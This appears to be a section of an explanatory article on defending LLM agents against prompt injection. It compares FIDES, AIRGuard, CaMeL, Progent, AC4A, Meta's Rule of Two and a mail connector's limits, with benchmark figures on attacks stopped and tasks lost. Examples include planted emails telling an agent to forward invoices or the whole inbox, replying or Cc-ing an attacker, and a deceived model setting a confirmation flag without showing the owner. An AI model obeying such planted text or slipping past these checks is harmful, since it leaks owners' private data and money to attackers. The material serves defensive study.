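Before a tool call runs, FIDES compares these labels with the policy for that tool. A policy can require that only trusted data influenced the decision to make the call. For tools that send or publish, it can also require that every recipient is allowed to read all the data involved. If the assistant has read all three items in the table and tries to open a public issue, the call violates both requirements. FIDES doesn't have to find the planted instruction or judge whether the model obeyed it.

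The first test, applied strictly, would also stop most useful work, because a single email from a stranger makes the whole context untrusted. FIDES therefore stores a tool's result in a variable if adding it to the conversation would make the labels stricter. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool without seeing its contents. If the plan depends on those contents, FIDES can examine the hidden text and allow only an answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no, which leaves little room for an instruction.

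Even the honest bug report needs an exception, because the customer emailed it to the developer privately and the labels don't permit publishing it. The developer has to decide that bug reports from customers may become public.

In AgentDojo tests in 2025, agents completed a broad range of tasks under FIDES's rules. Shi and colleagues note that FIDES's guarantee depends on labels someone must assign in advance. The guarantee fails if the developer labels as trusted a page that strangers can edit.

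### Checking authority at the moment of action

Several systems from 2026 combine ideas from these designs and decide whether to allow each action just before the agent takes it. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) is based on the principle that outside text can inform an agent but can't authorise its actions. Only the owner's task, a protected policy or explicit consent can do that. For example, an installation guide that calls a website an "audit" service doesn't give the agent permission to send reports there.

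AIRGuard translates each tool call into a common form that records the action, its target, its expected effect and the text that prompted it. It checks whether the current task covers all of this. If not, it can inspect the action more closely, run it in a sandbox, ask the owner or block it. AIRGuard also estimates risk, but it doesn't permit an action outside the task just because the estimate is low. It keeps a record of earlier steps, so it can react when an agent reads a password and then contacts a website.

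| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks without AIRGuard | With AIRGuard | Ordinary tasks completed without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrap, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.3% | 5.5% | 88% | 84% |
| DTAP-150, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 6% | 94% | 76% |
| DTAP-150, GPT-5.4-mini | 22% | 4% | 86% | 75% |

AgentTrap hides attacks in skills and helper files, and DTAP-150 covers tasks such as finance and legal work done through MCP tools. With GPT-5.4-mini, Qin and colleagues also tried putting AIRGuard's policy in the prompt without enforcing it in code. Attacks succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 4% when code enforced the policy, which is good evidence for enforcement outside the model. However, enforcement reduced task completion by 11 percentage points, while the prompt alone did not reduce it.

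AIRGuard's protection is less certain than a fixed rule's because it depends partly on detecting risk. When attacks on two GPT models still succeeded on AgentTrap, the most common cause was that AIRGuard didn't detect that the decisive step was dangerous.

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) expresses such judgments as explicit logical rules, including rules against combinations such as reading sensitive data and then using the network. It classified all of the paper's 20 test scenarios correctly, but did substantially worse without the rules on combinations. Twenty scenarios are too few to estimate how it would perform elsewhere. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) offers a central policy server with adapters for LangChain and AutoGen, but reports no tests of how well it stops attacks.

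All of these systems move trust from the agent's model to something else:

| System | What it trusts | What a deceived model can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | The owner's request, the rules and whoever approves wider ones | Make any call that fits a rule |
| MiniScope | The owner's decisions and the service's description of its scopes | Make any call within an approved scope |
| AC4A | Whoever grants permissions and the code that matches calls to resources | Perform any approved action on an approved resource |
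| CaMeL | The owner's request, the policies and the records of who may read what | Supply a wrong value that the policy accepts |
| FIDES | The labels and the policies | Act on false or hostile text from a source labelled trusted |
| AIRGuard | The task, the policy, the trust labels and its own estimate of risk | Take a harmful step that looks like part of the task |

They also assume that tools do what they promise, so none of them would have exposed postmark-mcp's extra copies.

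### The cost in finished tasks

Developers usually choose how to test their own defences, so a comparison by other researchers is more useful. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, ran five defences on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. The five included Permission Assistant, in which a model compares each call with the owner's request, and the classifier behind Claude Code's Auto mode.

They tested each defence on thousands of calls that the tasks didn't need and recorded which ones it would have allowed. They did this instead of measuring successful attacks because AgentDojo's standard attack no longer worked on their undefended agent. They weighted an unnecessary payment much more heavily than an unnecessary calendar lookup. They also counted how many of AgentDojo's attacks each defence would have permitted if the model had attempted them.

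| Defence | Tasks finished without it | Tasks finished with it | Unneeded access left open, weighted by harm | Attacks it would have permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 87.6% | 87.6% | 10.3% | 34 of 609 |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | 92.4% | 89.0% | 30.1% | 74 of 581 |
| Permission Assistant | 85.6% | 74.2% | 8.1% | 25 of 609 |
| CaMeL | 86.6% | 64.9% | 9.0% | 16 of 609 |
| AC4A | 85.6% | 50.5% | 11.1% | 46 of 609 |

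Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the policies or made the decisions in every row. Sonnet 4.5 carried out the tasks in some rows and Sonnet 5 in others, so each defence is best compared with its own undefended run.

The systems differ far more in how much they reduce task completion than in how much protection they give. Progent and AC4A left about the same amount of access open, but task completion fell by 35 percentage points with AC4A and did not fall with Progent. The small differences in open access between Progent, Permission Assistant, CaMeL and AC4A mean little, because three identical runs of AC4A gave figures from 9.6% to 13.6%. Bias is unlikely to explain AC4A's poor result, since Reshabh Sharma created AC4A and also led this study.

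CaMeL lost 22 percentage points here, compared with seven in its developers' figures. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, it lost only four.

Restricting the arguments passed to tools clearly helps. Allowing only the tools each task needed, but with any arguments, left 35.5% of the unneeded access open, while rules written with knowledge of the correct solution left 0.2%. None of the five defences came close to 0.2%, so policies could be much tighter.

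Sharma and colleagues describe only Auto mode as deployed, and it left open about three times as much unneeded access as the others. Auto mode's figure covers only the calls that its agent could be made to attempt. Developers can add Progent to LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, and the code for CaMeL and AC4A is public, but this doesn't show that companies rely on them. GitHub uses a narrower form of the same idea, in which a separate job performs write operations for an agent.

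### Meta's Rule of Two

Owners can apply a simpler version of these ideas without new software. In October 2025, Meta published the "Agents Rule of Two", which draws on a rule for the Chromium browser and on Willison's lethal trifecta. Until models can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
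- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three properties, the agent should work under supervision, such as human approval or another reliable check. The developer's assistant has all three when it reads a customer's email in the main mailbox and opens a public issue. If customers write to a separate mailbox with nothing private in it, the assistant can handle their reports with only the first and third.

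Willison welcomed the rule because it also covers harmful changes, which the lethal trifecta leaves out. But he objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things "safe". An agent with no access to private data can still fill a public repository with false reports or delete the real ones. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". This change weakens the rule, because an owner can no longer accept an agent with two of the properties without asking what it can change.

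The exception for human approval is another weakness, since people approve most of what an agent asks for. The rule can also fail across sessions. If an agent saves a stranger's instruction to its memory in one session and reads private files in the next, each session may follow the rule even though the two together break it.

### Simpler limits on a mail assistant

Limits like these work by reducing the range of tasks the agent can perform. A 2025 paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describes design patterns that deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks. An owner can do the same with a mail assistant by choosing a connector that limits its actions.

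Considus, which makes a connector for Proton Mail, describes the limits of the connector's defences in *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026). The connector has a read-only mode, a full mode, and an `organise` mode in which the assistant can file, label and draft messages but has no tool for sending them. Removing the tool is better than refusing each attempt to send, because even a deceived model can't use a tool it doesn't have.

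| Measure | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| No sending tool | All mail through this connector | Hiding a message in another folder, writing a misleading draft, leaking data through other tools |
| Recipients limited to addresses seen in message headers | Mail to an address that appears only in a message's text or an attachment | A reply to the attacker |
| One fixed recipient | Mail to anyone else | Sending private or false text to that person |
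| Fixed sender addresses | Mail in someone else's name | Harmful mail in the owner's name |
| A confirmation setting that the model controls | Sending by a model that follows the procedure | Sending by a deceived model |
| A separate account for strangers' mail | Access to the main mailbox | Access to other strangers' messages |
| A separate agent for strangers' mail | Direct use of the main agent's tools | Instructions hidden in the separate agent's summary |

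Considus defends the rule on recipients most strongly. The connector records where each address came from. If an email contains an instruction to forward all invoices to an address in its text, the connector blocks the action, and no wording can override the block. The owner can add an exception only in a configuration file.

But the rule accepts any address in a From, To, Cc or Reply-To line, so a stranger who has sent one email counts as a correspondent. The attacker can ask the assistant to reply with the invoices, or put another address in the Cc line. A reply tool that can write only to the accountant would prevent this for invoices, but not for customer support, where the assistant has to answer strangers.

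Considus calls its confirmation step "a speed bump and not a wall". The model is supposed to show the owner the recipient, subject and text before setting `confirmed=true`, but a deceived model can set it without showing the owner anything. The approval prompts in OpenClaw and ChatGPT are stronger because the application waits for the person's answer.

A separate agent with no tools can read emailed bug reports and pass its findings to the main assistant, but if it returns a free-text summary, a stranger's sentence can reach the main assistant inside it. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) treats any channel between two agents as working in both directions, because content that a helper returns can carry a planted instruction. It is safer for ordinary code to accept only fixed fields from the reading agent, such as a version number and one of five problem types, though the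 developer then has to open the original email for anything that doesn't fit.

### Harm within the rules

A restriction on actions can't correct false data, such as the wrong bank account number on an invoice. CaMeL's reading model may copy the wrong number accurately. FIDES could mark the number as untrusted and stop the payment, but it would do the same with a genuine number from a new supplier. The owner needs to check the number against another source, such as an earlier invoice or a phone call to the supplier. Progent also doesn't cover attacks that only change what an agent says, or that lead it to prefer one legitimate product over another.

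One AgentDojo task shows how hard it is to distinguish a correct action from a harmful one that uses the same tool. A user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The notice raises the rent by 100, so the agent should change a standing order from 1,100 to 1,200. Sharma and colleagues tested each defence with the correct change and several wrong amounts, including 0.01. With Sonnet 5, Progent and AC4A allowed every amount, while CaMeL refused them all, including the correct one. Permission Assistant decided correctly each time, but it relies on a model to judge each call.

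Having a model write the policy brings back some of the uncertainty that these systems are meant to remove. The code enforces a given policy the same way each time, but the model can write a different policy for the same request. When Sharma and colleagues repeated their tests with identical input, the five defences gave the same result for 91% to 98% of the calls. Vague requests make this worse. If the owner writes "sort out this customer's problem", a model could reasonably write rules that allow a reply, a refund or a change to the code. A person can check a two-line policy, but is unlikely to read a new one carefully for every task.

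Tasks are hardest when the owner wants the agent to follow instructions in an email. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list emailed by Alice. The task is to summarize the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's own Slack account. A planner that never sees the list can't determine that the task involves Slack. Progent at first allows the agent only to find Alice's email, then requests approval for it to read other mail and post the summary. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, Progent limits the posting permission to that recipient.

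One of the recent emails contains a planted request to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. To comply, the agent would need a new permission to send email, which the user can refuse. But if an attacker has taken over Alice's account and written the to-do list, the harmful request is in the message the user told the agent to obey. Progent can still ask the user to approve the extra access, but its rules cannot establish whether Alice wrote the list.
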